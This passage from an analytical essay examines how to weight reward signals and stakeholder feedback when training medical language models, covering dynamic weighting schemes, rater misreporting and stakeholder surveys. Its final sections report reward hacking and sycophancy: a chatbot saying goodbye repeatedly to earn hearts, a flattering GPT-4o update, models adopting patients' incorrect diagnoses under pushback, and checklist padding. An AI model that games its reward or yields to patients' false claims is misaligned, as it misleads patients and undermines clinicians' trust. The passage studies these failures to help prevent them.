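Under the second scheme, further improvement doesn't reduce a signal's weight once the model reaches the target. The first scheme kept cutting the weight for as long as the signal's share was too high, which made the model forget skills it had mastered. In Quark's training curves, the weights under the second scheme start high and decline smoothly, and image search doesn't collapse.

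The developers also tried removing one factor at a time. Without the difficulty factor, the honesty reward fell below zero during training. Without pessimism, the scores for tables and practicality became unstable and deteriorated late in training. Without redundancy, honesty improved more slowly and user approval was lower. These tests suggest that each factor helped, but a larger fixed weight on honesty might have prevented the fall in the honesty reward just as well.

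The pessimism factor is meant to stop an average from hiding rare but fatal errors, but it depends on an average itself. If 99% of answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 1% are dangerous answers with a confidence of 0.05, the average is 0.89 and the factor stays at 1. A larger weight on a correctness score also can't help with errors that the score doesn't detect, although the developers present the factor as a remedy for false claims that their checking program misses.

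### What physicians and users made of the results

Senior physicians compared answers to 100 hard cases, including rare diseases, patients with several conditions and ethical dilemmas. They didn't know which version of the model had written each answer. The table shows how two versions compared with the model trained with equal contributions, and how many severe errors the physicians found in each.

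| Version | Won | Tied | Lost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | – | – | – | 21 |
| Equal contributions with instruction fine-tuning | 36 | 46 | 18 | 13 |
| Three factors | 32 | 53 | 15 | 9 |

The second scheme is probably better than the first, because a split as uneven as 32 to 15 would occur only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. Most of the drop in severe errors came from medical correctness, where they fell from 15 to 8. But instruction fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, removed 8 of the 21 severe errors without changing the weighting scheme. The remaining difference, 13 against 9, could easily be chance in a sample of 100.

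The review also lacks a comparison with well-chosen fixed weights, which is the comparison a hospital would most want. Beating a scheme known to oscillate doesn't show that weights need to change during training. Simpler systems are still common. For example, *G-CARL* (2026), which trains a model to explain medical reports to patients, just adds up scores for factual accuracy, a checklist and format, each multiplied by a coefficient.

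Quark's developers tested user feedback separately. In a live test, the completion rate, which they treat as a sign of whether users will come back, rose from 63.96% to 70.18%. The share of users who rated an answer rose from 1.33% to 1.41%, and the share of ratings that were positive rose from 57.14% to 58.46%. The share of questions that users had to rephrase stayed at 28.11%. The paper doesn't report how many people were in each group, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller changes are more than chance variation. None of these measures shows whether the answers were correct.

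An offline test suggests that user approval came at a price.

| Version | Honesty | Relevance | Comprehensiveness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.165 | 424.6 |
| Normalised rewards | 0.830 | 0.935 | 0.225 | 573.1 |
| Normalised rewards with likes and dislikes | 0.779 | 0.940 | 0.206 | 412.0 |

Adding likes and dislikes cut the honesty score from 0.830 to 0.779, which erased 85% of the gain from training. Answers also became more than a quarter shorter, so users may have been rewarding brevity. A hospital might accept slightly less comprehensive answers so that patients finish reading them, but it should be much less willing to give up honesty. These figures are the best evidence from a real product that patients' approval and clinical validity can conflict, although Quark's users aren't necessarily patients.

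### When the signals stand for people

Quark's second scheme weights qualities of an answer. Using it to weight feedback from clinicians, patients and administrators instead would turn technical choices into decisions about whose views count.

The redundancy factor prevents double counting when two format checkers measure almost the same thing. But it also lowers the weight of clinicians' and patients' feedback when the two groups agree about an answer, even though their agreement is useful evidence that the answer is good.

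The factor ignores the sign of a correlation, so it also lowers the weights of groups that oppose each other. Suppose clinicians' and patients' scores have a correlation of −0.9, and administrators' scores are unrelated to either. With equal base weights, clinicians and patients each get a redundancy factor of 1 / 1.9, or 0.53, while administrators keep 1. Administrators' share of the total weight rises from a third to 49% only because the other two groups disagree.

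A group that disagrees with the others can also end up with less weight. In the warfarin example, administrators' scores have a correlation of −0.87 with clinicians' scores and −0.70 with patients', so the factor would cut the administrators' share from 33% to 28%. Three replies are far too few to estimate a correlation, but the factor would have the same effect over thousands of replies if the pattern held.

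Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, take the sign into account. They add up the rewards as usual and then divide the total by a number that depends on all the correlations:

divisor = square root of the sum of every entry in the correlation table

With two rewards, the table has four entries, two of which are 1 because each reward correlates perfectly with itself. The divisor is 1.95 if the rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and 0.45 if the correlation is −0.9. It applies to the whole total, so neither reward gains influence over the other. On coding tasks, the method raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. However, when rewards are opposed, the small divisor magnifies what remains after their scores partly cancel out. In health care, questions on which clinicians and patients sharply disagree may deserve human review more than stronger training.

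The difficulty factor gives more weight to a group that is further from its target, so it has some of the appeal of the maximin rule. But if the factor uses frozen scores, every group starts at zero, no matter how satisfied it was originally. Clinicians whose average was 0.8 and patients whose average was 0.3 would seem equally in need of help unless the developers gave them different targets.

The factor can also reverse a deliberate choice of weights. Suppose a hospital gives clinicians a base weight of 2 and patients a base weight of 1. If clinicians' scores are at their target and patients' scores are 0.6 below theirs, a sensitivity of 2 multiplies the patients' weight by e^1.2, or 3.32. Patients then outweigh clinicians by 3.32 to 2. The order might reverse again a few hundred steps later, without anyone having reconsidered whose view mattered more.

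Zhao argues that when AI helps turn people's goals into rewards, developers should be able to trace each part of a reward back to what a stakeholder said. A log of Quark's weights would show their values at each step, but the reason for each value would be the model's recent progress. Only the base weights, targets and sensitivities reflect someone's judgement, and the description of the scheme doesn't give their values.

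The weights can still move during training. A hospital could openly set a target for how well the model must serve each group and let the algorithm find the weights, as Safe RLHF does with its limit on harm. The hospital would then decide how to balance the groups by setting the targets, and it could check at the end of training whether the model had met them.

### Keeping priorities separate from progress

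*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a score's priority from the model's learning progress by multiplying a fixed priority weight by one that tracks learning. The second weight is proportional to each score's standard deviation divided by its average, so a score that has nearly stopped varying loses influence. In an experiment on tool use, the model learned correctness within about 30 steps and format much later, the reverse of the order reported for Quark. Which goal is easier depends on the task, so a scheme that assumes format always comes first could fail.

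The priority weights stay fixed in this method, but the final weights may not reflect them. Suppose 98% of answers pass a safety check and 50% pass a clarity check, and the hospital gives safety twice the priority of clarity. The standard deviation divided by the average is 0.14 for safety and 1 for clarity. Even with double the priority, safety gets only 22% of the total weight. That might be efficient for learning, but the 2% of answers that fail the safety check are the ones a hospital most needs to fix.

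The gains from this method were small. Compared with fixed weights and separate normalisation, it raised accuracy on a test of tool use from 33.8% to 34.0% with one model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with another.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that two other self-adjusting methods consistently beat fixed weights. The gains were limited, however, for models in which two goals truly conflicted, such as those that became less accurate whenever their answers got shorter. These are the cases in which the weights matter most to a hospital, but the paper leaves the question of which goal should come first to future work.

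Fixed weights can also work better when developers add a priority rule. Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct solutions. On a hard mathematics test, this raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong solutions rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on brevity then had a more predictable effect.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, apply a stricter rule. For each question, they adjust the secondary scores as little as possible so that none of them ranks an answer above one with a higher primary score. In the warfarin example, suppose clinicians' scores are primary and patients' scores are secondary. Clinicians prefer A to B, but patients give A 0.40 and B 0.90. The method replaces both patient scores with their average, 0.65, and leaves C at 0.30. With equal weights, A now beats B by 1.55 to 1.35, whereas B would have won by 1.60 to 1.30 without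 the adjustment.

Leng and colleagues tested their method on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, writing and following instructions. The table shows the average scores for three models.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, scores normalised separately | 54.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| Self-adjusting weights (SAW) | 54.2 | 58.0 | 54.5 |
| Fixed weights with a priority rule (CONCUR) | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |

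The self-adjusting weights made almost no difference here, while the priority rule added about five points. None of the benchmarks was medical, and the secondary scores were mostly for length, so the rule might work less well with patients' views. Under the rule, even a tiny difference in the primary score overrides the secondary one, which Leng and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes wrong. The default version also ignores secondary scores among answers that all have full primary marks. In a hospital, this would mean that patients' views could not be used to choose between answers that clinicians consider equally good.

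### Weights that depend on the question or the reader

Weights can also vary from one question to the next. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that scores an answer on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small network called a gate uses the question to set a weight for each quality. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight for a question likely to provoke a harmful answer and a small one for a mathematics problem. The "experts" in a mixture of experts are parts of the model, not people.

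Most of the 19 scores tended to rise with response length, so the researchers first subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation. They then kept the scores fixed and trained the gate on preference comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The gain can't all be due to the gate, since ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings.

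In theory, weights that can vary should do at least as well as fixed ones, because a gate could give every question the same weights. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) proves a related result for merging several models into one, where a mix that depends on the context can achieve combinations of rewards that a fixed mix can't.

The gate's weights depend on its training data, which is a problem for a hospital. ArmoRM's gate learned the weights that best predicted the choices in ten pooled datasets. If patients supplied most of the comparisons about drugs, a gate trained this way would learn to weight drug answers as patients do, even if clinicians supplied most of the comparisons on other topics. This would bring back the problem of weighting by head count, separately for each kind of question.

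A gate whose only input is the question also can't adjust the weights to suit the person asking. A nurse and a patient asking about a relative might both type "Can I give ibuprofen with warfarin?" Weights of 0.6 for clinicians and 0.2 for each other group would select the technical reply A, which might suit the nurse. Equal weights would select the plain reply B, which would suit the patient better.

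*MiCRo* models raters as a mixture of subgroups and learns several sets of scores. It then uses a small number of examples to learn how to weight those scores based on the user's instructions, demographics or past conversations. This could help the system recognise a nurse, but demographics are a risky guide to what a patient wants. A model that learned to give older patients less detail might be right on average and still fail the many older patients who want a full explanation.

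The reader could instead state the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model to follow percentages at the start of a prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The reward uses the same percentages during training, so the model learns to produce different answers for different weights. A hospital could use this method to let patients choose between detail and simplicity without letting them change the weight on clinical validity. Few patients would know what a 70% setting means, so a choice between "short answer" and "full explanation" would probably work better.

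Varying weights make a reward model harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026) traced where preferences form inside two reward models. In an ordinary one, the difference between two answers' scores usually reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In the other, ArmoRM, that point varied much more between pairs of answers, which the paper attributes to the gate. A hospital can still read the gate's weights, though. It could run a few hundred typical questions through the gate, list the average weights for drug questions, test results and appointments, and have clinicians and patients object to any that seem wrong. A hospital with only a few kinds of question could skip the gate and write that table of weights itself.

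## Who should set the weights, and how?

A hospital that creates its own table of weights has to decide who sets them. Clinicians understand the medicine, patients live with the results, and administrators are accountable for the organisation. Each group therefore has a good claim to set some of the weights, but not all of them.

### Who has the best claim?

Clinicians can tell when an answer is dangerous. They may also lose their licence or be sued if a patient follows bad advice they approved. Some health researchers let clinicians alone set the weights. *Determining essential priorities for future investigation*, a plan for ranking research questions about image-guided cancer treatment, reserves the weights for specialists because they know the subject and the constraints of daily practice. That knowledge is a good reason to let clinicians settle facts. But doctors don't learn from medical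 training how much a patient should mind an injection, and the experiments on cholesterol and diabetes drugs suggest that they often guess wrong.

The argument for giving patients the most weight is that they bear the consequences and have a right to make an informed choice. A competent adult may refuse a treatment even when refusing is unwise, so it seems odd to give patients little say over how a model explains that treatment. However, a choice is informed only if the information is correct, and patients often can't judge whether it is. The right also belongs to each patient individually, so a majority who like short answers have no right to decide for someone who wants the details. The argument therefore supports letting each reader choose more than it supports giving patients as a group a large weight.

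Equal weights are easy to explain and stop any one group from dominating. But the result depends on how the hospital defines the groups. If doctors and nurses count separately, the clinicians' share rises from a third to a half. The make-up of a panel can also determine how much say each group has. For *Comprehensive value assessment of drugs using a multi-criteria decision analysis*, researchers in Taiwan asked 30 people to weight the criteria for judging cancer drugs. Eight were experts and scholars, five represented hospitals and three represented patient groups. No patients took part as individuals. If every respondent counts equally, patient groups have 10% of the say, and nobody had to justify that share.

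The remaining option is to divide authority by subject. Clinicians would decide whether an answer is correct, patients whether it is clear and which personal values it should serve, and administrators, with their lawyers, what the law requires. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives a useful argument for this. He distinguishes three reasons for a developer to follow a rater's judgement:

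- **Extension:** the rater applies the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge.
- **Evidence:** the rater knows something about a question that has an independent answer, such as whether a dose is right.
- **Authority:** the rater represents the people affected, and so has standing to settle a question that has no independent answer.

These roles call for different raters and different checks. A hospital should choose raters for their knowledge when it wants evidence from them, and agreement among them is a good sign. It should choose representatives by a random or representative draw, and has no reason to expect them to agree. Dropping patient representatives who disagree with its doctors would defeat the purpose of recruiting them. Coyne also warns that a developer can advertise outside input while keeping control, so that responsibility seems to shift when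 it hasn't.

Dividing authority doesn't remove the need for weights, because making an answer clearer can also make it less complete. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests asking again whether the developer's standards, evidence or representatives should settle the conflict. The question is sensible, but Coyne leaves the hospital to answer it.

### A frightened patient

Dividing authority by subject doesn't settle who should decide when a question falls under several subjects at once. Suppose a patient about to start warfarin to prevent a stroke writes that she is terrified of bleeding and asks what could go wrong. Clinicians could claim the right to decide how much to tell her, because a long list of risks might scare her away from a drug she needs. Patients could claim it because how much to know about one's own body is a personal matter. Administrators could claim it because consent rules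 may require the hospital to disclose certain risks.

The hospital can narrow the question by always including what the law requires and the warning signs a patient would need to recognise to get help in time. Beyond that, the model can give a short answer and offer more. Deciding what belongs in the short answer is hard because a frightened patient may never ask for the rest, and she can't judge the value of information she hasn't seen.

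Patients who have already started the drug seem best placed to draw that line, since they remember being afraid and know what they later wished someone had told them. Clinicians with evidence of harm, such as more patients stopping the drug, could overrule them. Another hospital might reasonably put the burden of proof on the patients instead.

The division of authority changes when the reader is a clinician. Ding and colleagues describe models that summarise records for clinicians as well as chatbots that explain drug interactions to patients. Clinicians should judge whether a summary is clear to them, and they can catch some of its errors. But patients should keep their say over values. A summary that puts the strongest cholesterol drug first and mentions the injections in the last line has already favoured one option, and the patient will never see it. Patients should therefore help decide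 which considerations a clinician's tool must show.

### Ways to measure a weight

Asking people to rate each criterion's importance from 0 to 10 doesn't work well, because they can rate every criterion as important. Other methods make them choose between criteria.

In the analytic hierarchy process, an interviewer asks which of two criteria matters more, and how many times more. If a panel member says that clinical validity matters three times as much as clarity, and clarity twice as much as compliance, the weights are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If she then says that validity matters only four times as much as compliance, rather than six, the method calculates compromise weights and measures how inconsistent her answers were. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*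 that US officials use this process to set the weights in the score that ranks patients waiting for a lung transplant.

Such questions are weak because "importance" is vague unless people know how much each score can vary. Swing weighting addresses this problem. *Developing and validating a multi-criteria decision analytic tool*, a study on judging the value of cancer trials, used it by asking respondents to consider how much they would gain if each criterion improved from its worst level to its best, and to rank those improvements. The top one received 100 points, and respondents scored the others against it.

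Suppose a hospital panel does this for the three groups' scores, after looking at the range of scores among the model's actual replies.

| Group | Lowest to highest score | Points for the full rise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.80 to 0.90 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Patients | 0.30 to 0.90 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Administrators | 0.50 to 0.90 | 40 | 0.20 |

The panel has decided that a 0.1 rise in the clinicians' score is worth 60% as much as a 0.6 rise in the patients' score. Per point, the clinicians' score therefore counts 3.6 times as much, so the 60% figure doesn't mean the panel decided that clinicians matter less than patients.

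Suppose administrators score two replies equally. Clinicians give the first 0.90 and patients give it 0.50, while both groups give the second 0.80. To use the weights properly, the hospital rescales each group's scores so that the bottom of that group's range is 0 and the top is 1. The first reply then gets 0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.33, or 0.47, and the second gets 0.30 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.83, or 0.42. If the hospital multiplies the original scores by the same weights, the second reply wins by 0.64 to 0.52.

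The weights also go out of date when the range of scores changes. If a new version of the model made worse mistakes, and clinicians' scores ran from 0.50 to 0.90, the rise from the lowest score to the highest would be four times as large. A panel that valued each increase of 0.1 as before would give the full rise 240 points, and the clinicians' weight would go from 0.30 to 0.63 without anyone changing their mind. A hospital should record the range next to every weight.

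Discrete choice experiments, like the ones on cholesterol and diabetes drugs, don't require people to assign numbers, but people can compare only a limited number of features at once. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* describes a project that needed weights for up to 18 outcomes in some countries. The researchers used swing weighting for the long lists and choice experiments for a shorter core list, and warned that the two sets of weights aren't directly comparable.

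The method used to set weights can change which criterion ranks first. The review *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes interviews with 25 Russian health officials about drugs for rare diseases. The officials ranked the criteria differently when they used a 10-point scale than when they used swing weighting.

Deliberative panels let members hear evidence, question experts and argue before they decide. A patient might change her mind after hearing from someone with a different illness, which can't happen in a survey. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use ideas from the study of collective decisions when they choose whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. It cites research on selecting citizens'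 assemblies that represent a whole population as a guide to choosing whom to ask.

A panel is small, though, and confident speakers can dominate it. It still needs a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three well-known rules produce three different winners. The panel should agree on its rule before anyone knows how members will vote.

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that most surveys about organ allocation ask people to compare individual patients or decisions, when people care about the results of the whole system. The researchers instead asked participants an average of about 40 questions comparing overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a heart transplant. They then used a computer to search for the allocation policy that best matched the combined answers. By that measure, current US policy achieved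 66% of what was possible with perfect hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95%. The new policy was designed to do well by that measure, so the gap partly reflects how the researchers defined success.

A hospital could similarly ask clinicians, patients and administrators to weigh serious bleeds against nurses' time instead of rating single replies. But training needs a score for every reply, and it is very hard to tell how much one sentence changes the number of bleeds. Weights on outcomes are probably most useful for checking the trained model's results.

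### What five groups chose

The best real example of stakeholder weights in health care comes from a European project on people with several chronic illnesses. Rutten-van Mölken, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, surveyed 5,122 patients, informal carers, professionals, payers and policymakers in eight countries. Each person chose 18 times between two care programmes with different results for patients' health, well-being, experience of care and costs. The weights were meant for evaluating 17 real programmes. *Evaluating an integrated care pathway for frail elderly patients in Norway*, one of those evaluations, lists the Norwegian weights, and the table shows them for five of the eight criteria.

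| Criterion | Patients | Carers | Professionals | Payers | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of life | 0.249 | 0.273 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.243 |
| Psychological well-being | 0.175 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.149 |
| Physical functioning | 0.178 | 0.107 | 0.124 | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Social relationships | 0.110 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.117 | 0.144 |
| Cost | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.035 |

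All five groups put enjoyment of life first, but they would still disagree about some programmes. Patients and payers would favour a programme that took physical functioning from its worst level to its best over one that did the same for social relationships, while carers, professionals and policymakers would favour the social relationships programme. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but payers' priorities were not inherently opposed to patients'.

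Across the eight countries, professionals differed from patients more often than any other group did. In five countries, they gave less weight to physical functioning than patients did. In four countries, they gave more weight than patients did to person-centred care (care that fits the individual's needs and wishes). Professionals who rate answers on patients' behalf might therefore overvalue the qualities they associate with good care.

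The low weight on cost again depends partly on the range. In Norway, the cost of a programme varied only from 75,000 to 115,000 kroner per person a year. If the range had been twice as wide, and payers had valued each krone the same, their weight on cost would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.06. Stakeholder representatives also felt that the low weights didn't match how people make decisions in practice. Payers may have thought that cost shouldn't matter much in health care, or found it hard to answer only as payers. A hospital should be prepared for its administrators to state one set of weights and act on another.

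### Does a group have one view?

Assigning a weight to a stakeholder group assumes that the group has a shared view. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested this with 25 US physicians and 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Both options in each dilemma were medically reasonable. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option received more than 70% of the votes.

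The researchers also estimated which values lay behind the physicians' choices. They labelled each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each of four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing the patient good, avoiding harm, and fairness. They then found the weights that best predicted the choices. In the pooled data, the patient's wishes received 43.7% of the weight. But when the researchers analysed each physician individually, only 11 of the 25 had priorities that clearly differed from equal weights.

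These results overstate how much physicians disagree about ordinary questions, because the researchers selected dilemmas that pit values against each other. The percentages are also uncertain, because when physicians labelled the options again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels on average. Still, it seems that clinicians can agree on whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin without agreeing on what a patient should sacrifice for safety. The physicians also gave patients' wishes a large weight, so clinicians who had the final say on values would often hand the decision back to patients.

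A single trained model can hide this disagreement. Most of the 12 language models that Chandak and colleagues tested gave the same recommendation almost every time, even on dilemmas that split the physicians. Training on majority verdicts could turn a 55 to 45 split among physicians into the same advice for every patient.

Patients are no more uniform. Hoedemakers, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, analysed the European project's Dutch data and sorted 705 people into four classes by their choices alone. Of the patients, 36% were in a class that stressed enjoyment of life, 23% in one that leaned towards physical health, and 17% in one that stressed the experience of care. The other 24% showed no consistent priorities. Professionals fell into the same four classes in somewhat different proportions, so a person's group was a weak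 predictor of what they wanted. The groups also overlapped, as about half of the respondents identified with a second group and 30% of the professionals were informal carers themselves.

People in the inconsistent class were older, less educated and in worse health than the rest. Any method that gives more weight to consistent raters would reduce the influence of these people, who may depend most on a clear answer. Their choices may have been inconsistent because the survey was hard, not because they had no priorities. A hospital could check this by interviewing some of them in person and asking them to compare fewer features.

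Surveys can also miss some patients. Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues recruited most patients through internet panels, and expect that people with little education or poor health literacy were under-represented. Results from their translated surveys also differed by country. Patients in Hungary cared most about continuity of care, perhaps because access to care is harder there, while patients in most other countries put enjoyment of life first. A hospital whose patients speak several languages can't assume that weights from its English speakers suit its other patients.

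Few developers seem to look for these differences. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a review that screened 819 articles on AI in health care and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with building people's values into the design. Some patients also need someone to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest dedicated representatives for people who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children.

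### When a group exaggerates

Raters can benefit from misreporting their scores under a weighted sum, as they can when the hospital pools its feedback. If clinicians have a weight of 0.6 and patients 0.4, their scores from the warfarin example give reply B a total of 0.78 and reply A 0.70. Clinicians prefer A, and they can make it win by lowering their score for B from 0.70 to 0.50, which reduces B's total to 0.66.

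Patients may respond by doing the same. If each group gives its favourite reply 1 and the other 0, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The group with the larger weight then wins every disagreement, however little it cares about the result, and the scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that existing training methods, including the maximin method that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. For one method that maximises average satisfaction, they prove that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

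Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a method that never lets a rater gain by lying may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. The reason is a voting theorem that any rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can serve everyone else badly.

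One way to reduce raters' incentive to lie is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. Suppose patients want a weight of 0.2 on cautious wording, clinicians want 0.4 and administrators want 0.7. The average is 0.43 and the median is 0.4. If administrators claim to want 1.0, the average rises to 0.53 but the median doesn't change. With enough raters and comparisons, the method gets close to the best result and raters gain little by lying.

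This guarantee assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. It often can't in health answers, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The median also doesn't help when there are only two groups, because the median of two numbers is their average.

Another approach is to pay people for honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage truthful opinions even when nobody can check them, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. A hospital may do better to ask narrower questions. A clinician who has to name the warning sign an answer left out has less room to exaggerate than one who gives a score out of ten, and a patient can show that she understood an answer by explaining what she would do next.

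### Tracing a weight back to a person

Zhao wants rewards to be traceable and also recommends documenting who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken. A hospital's record of its stakeholder weights could look like this example, in which the entries are invented.

| What someone said | What the reward measures | Source of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: "I didn't know what to do that night" | Whether patients can name the next step | Patient panel, for a rise from 0.30 to 0.90 |
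| Pharmacist: "It never mentioned black stools" | Whether the answer lists signs of bleeding | None: every answer must pass |
| Clinic manager: "They all rang us anyway" | Staff minutes per message | Mixed panel, for a fall from ten minutes to two |

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure that could produce such a record. People first break a task down into its basic objectives and decide how to measure them. An algorithm then picks a smaller set of measures to represent the objectives, and answers to preference questions determine the weights. At each stage, the procedure keeps the whole range of weights that fits the answers so far. A hospital could use that range to see whether its panel's answers had settled a weight or left many others possible.

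Documenting how weights were set isn't enough if they don't come from real people. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* demonstrates swing weighting for a tool that screens for opioid misuse, and describes the resulting weights as documented and defensible. The weights come from hypothetical profiles, including a patient advocate and a hospital quality officer. The exercise shows how to run the method, but a hospital can't use the weights to learn what patients or quality officers want.

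Openness about the weights also makes it easier for raters to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can act strategically once they understand how their answers count. The hospital could publish the weights and the reasons for them after collecting each round of ratings, then use different raters in the next round.

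## How does a weighting fail, and how can it be tested?

A weighting can produce a bad model even when the right people chose it carefully. A hospital would normally check a weighting by using it to score existing answers and seeing whether clinicians, patients and administrators also think the highest-scoring ones are best. During training, however, the policy writes new answers and can come to rely on features that were too rare in the existing ones to affect the check.

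Suppose the patients' reward model overrates the phrase "nothing to worry about", which appears in 2% of existing answers. In a random pair of existing answers, the chance that exactly one contains the phrase is about 4%, so the flaw can lower the reward model's accuracy by at most about four percentage points. But a language model trained on the combined reward could put the phrase in every answer, which is much easier to learn than giving better medical advice. If the patients' score has a weight of 0.4 and the phrase raises that score by 0.2, it adds 0.08 to the combined reward.

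Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, saw this happen at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened to about 0.1% of messages. The reward model worked very well on existing systems. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. (*Quark Medical Alignment* cites this figure as a correlation with whether users keep coming back, but it concerns only the hearts.)

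The researchers then used the score as a reward. They trained three versions with different weights on hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Asking fewer questions may be harmless in casual chat, but a health model that stops asking which other medicines a patient takes could miss a dangerous combination.

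### Flattery and false reassurance

Adding a reward weakens the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. When Han and colleagues added a reward for hearts with a weight of 0.3, helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight to 54%. Something similar may have happened with an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

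OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). This was an early assessment, not an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effects. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so a hospital should test the full combination of rewards it plans to use.

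OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly. The company released the update based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

In medicine, the danger is that a model will agree with a mistaken patient. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, asked nine models to diagnose 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a different, incorrect diagnosis without adding any medical information. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. For these close diagnoses, the rates were lower for the two models behind the free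 versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient claimed to have a made-up disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 2.8% of the time, and one older open model agreed half the time.

A test that counts only how often a model agrees with the patient would miss some harmful changes. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close suggestions, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease also led the models to change their diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. The models seem to have been responding to the pushback itself, so a test needs to include patients who doubt the answer without suggesting another.

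The timing of the false claim also matters. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study with 1.2 million trials, uses two designs. In one, the user's first message contains the false claim, and the researchers count wrong answers that agree with it. In the other, the user objects after the model answers, so the researchers can count how often a correct answer changes. The first design covers a patient who writes "I've read that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin", and the second covers one who replies "but my brother takes both".

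Neither study shows that patients' ratings caused the behaviour. To find out, a hospital could train one version of its model with patients' ratings and one without, then test both on the same messages from patients with mistaken beliefs.

### Padding

A checklist gives points for what an answer contains, so the easiest way to score well is to include everything. *Quark Medical Alignment* reports that, early in reinforcement learning, its coverage rubrics led the model to write long, repetitive answers that matched more items. Quark's rubrics are generated automatically, but a checklist written by clinicians could have the same weakness.

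The developers added a penalty for answers that say little for their length:

adjusted score = rubric score / (length / number of key phrases)

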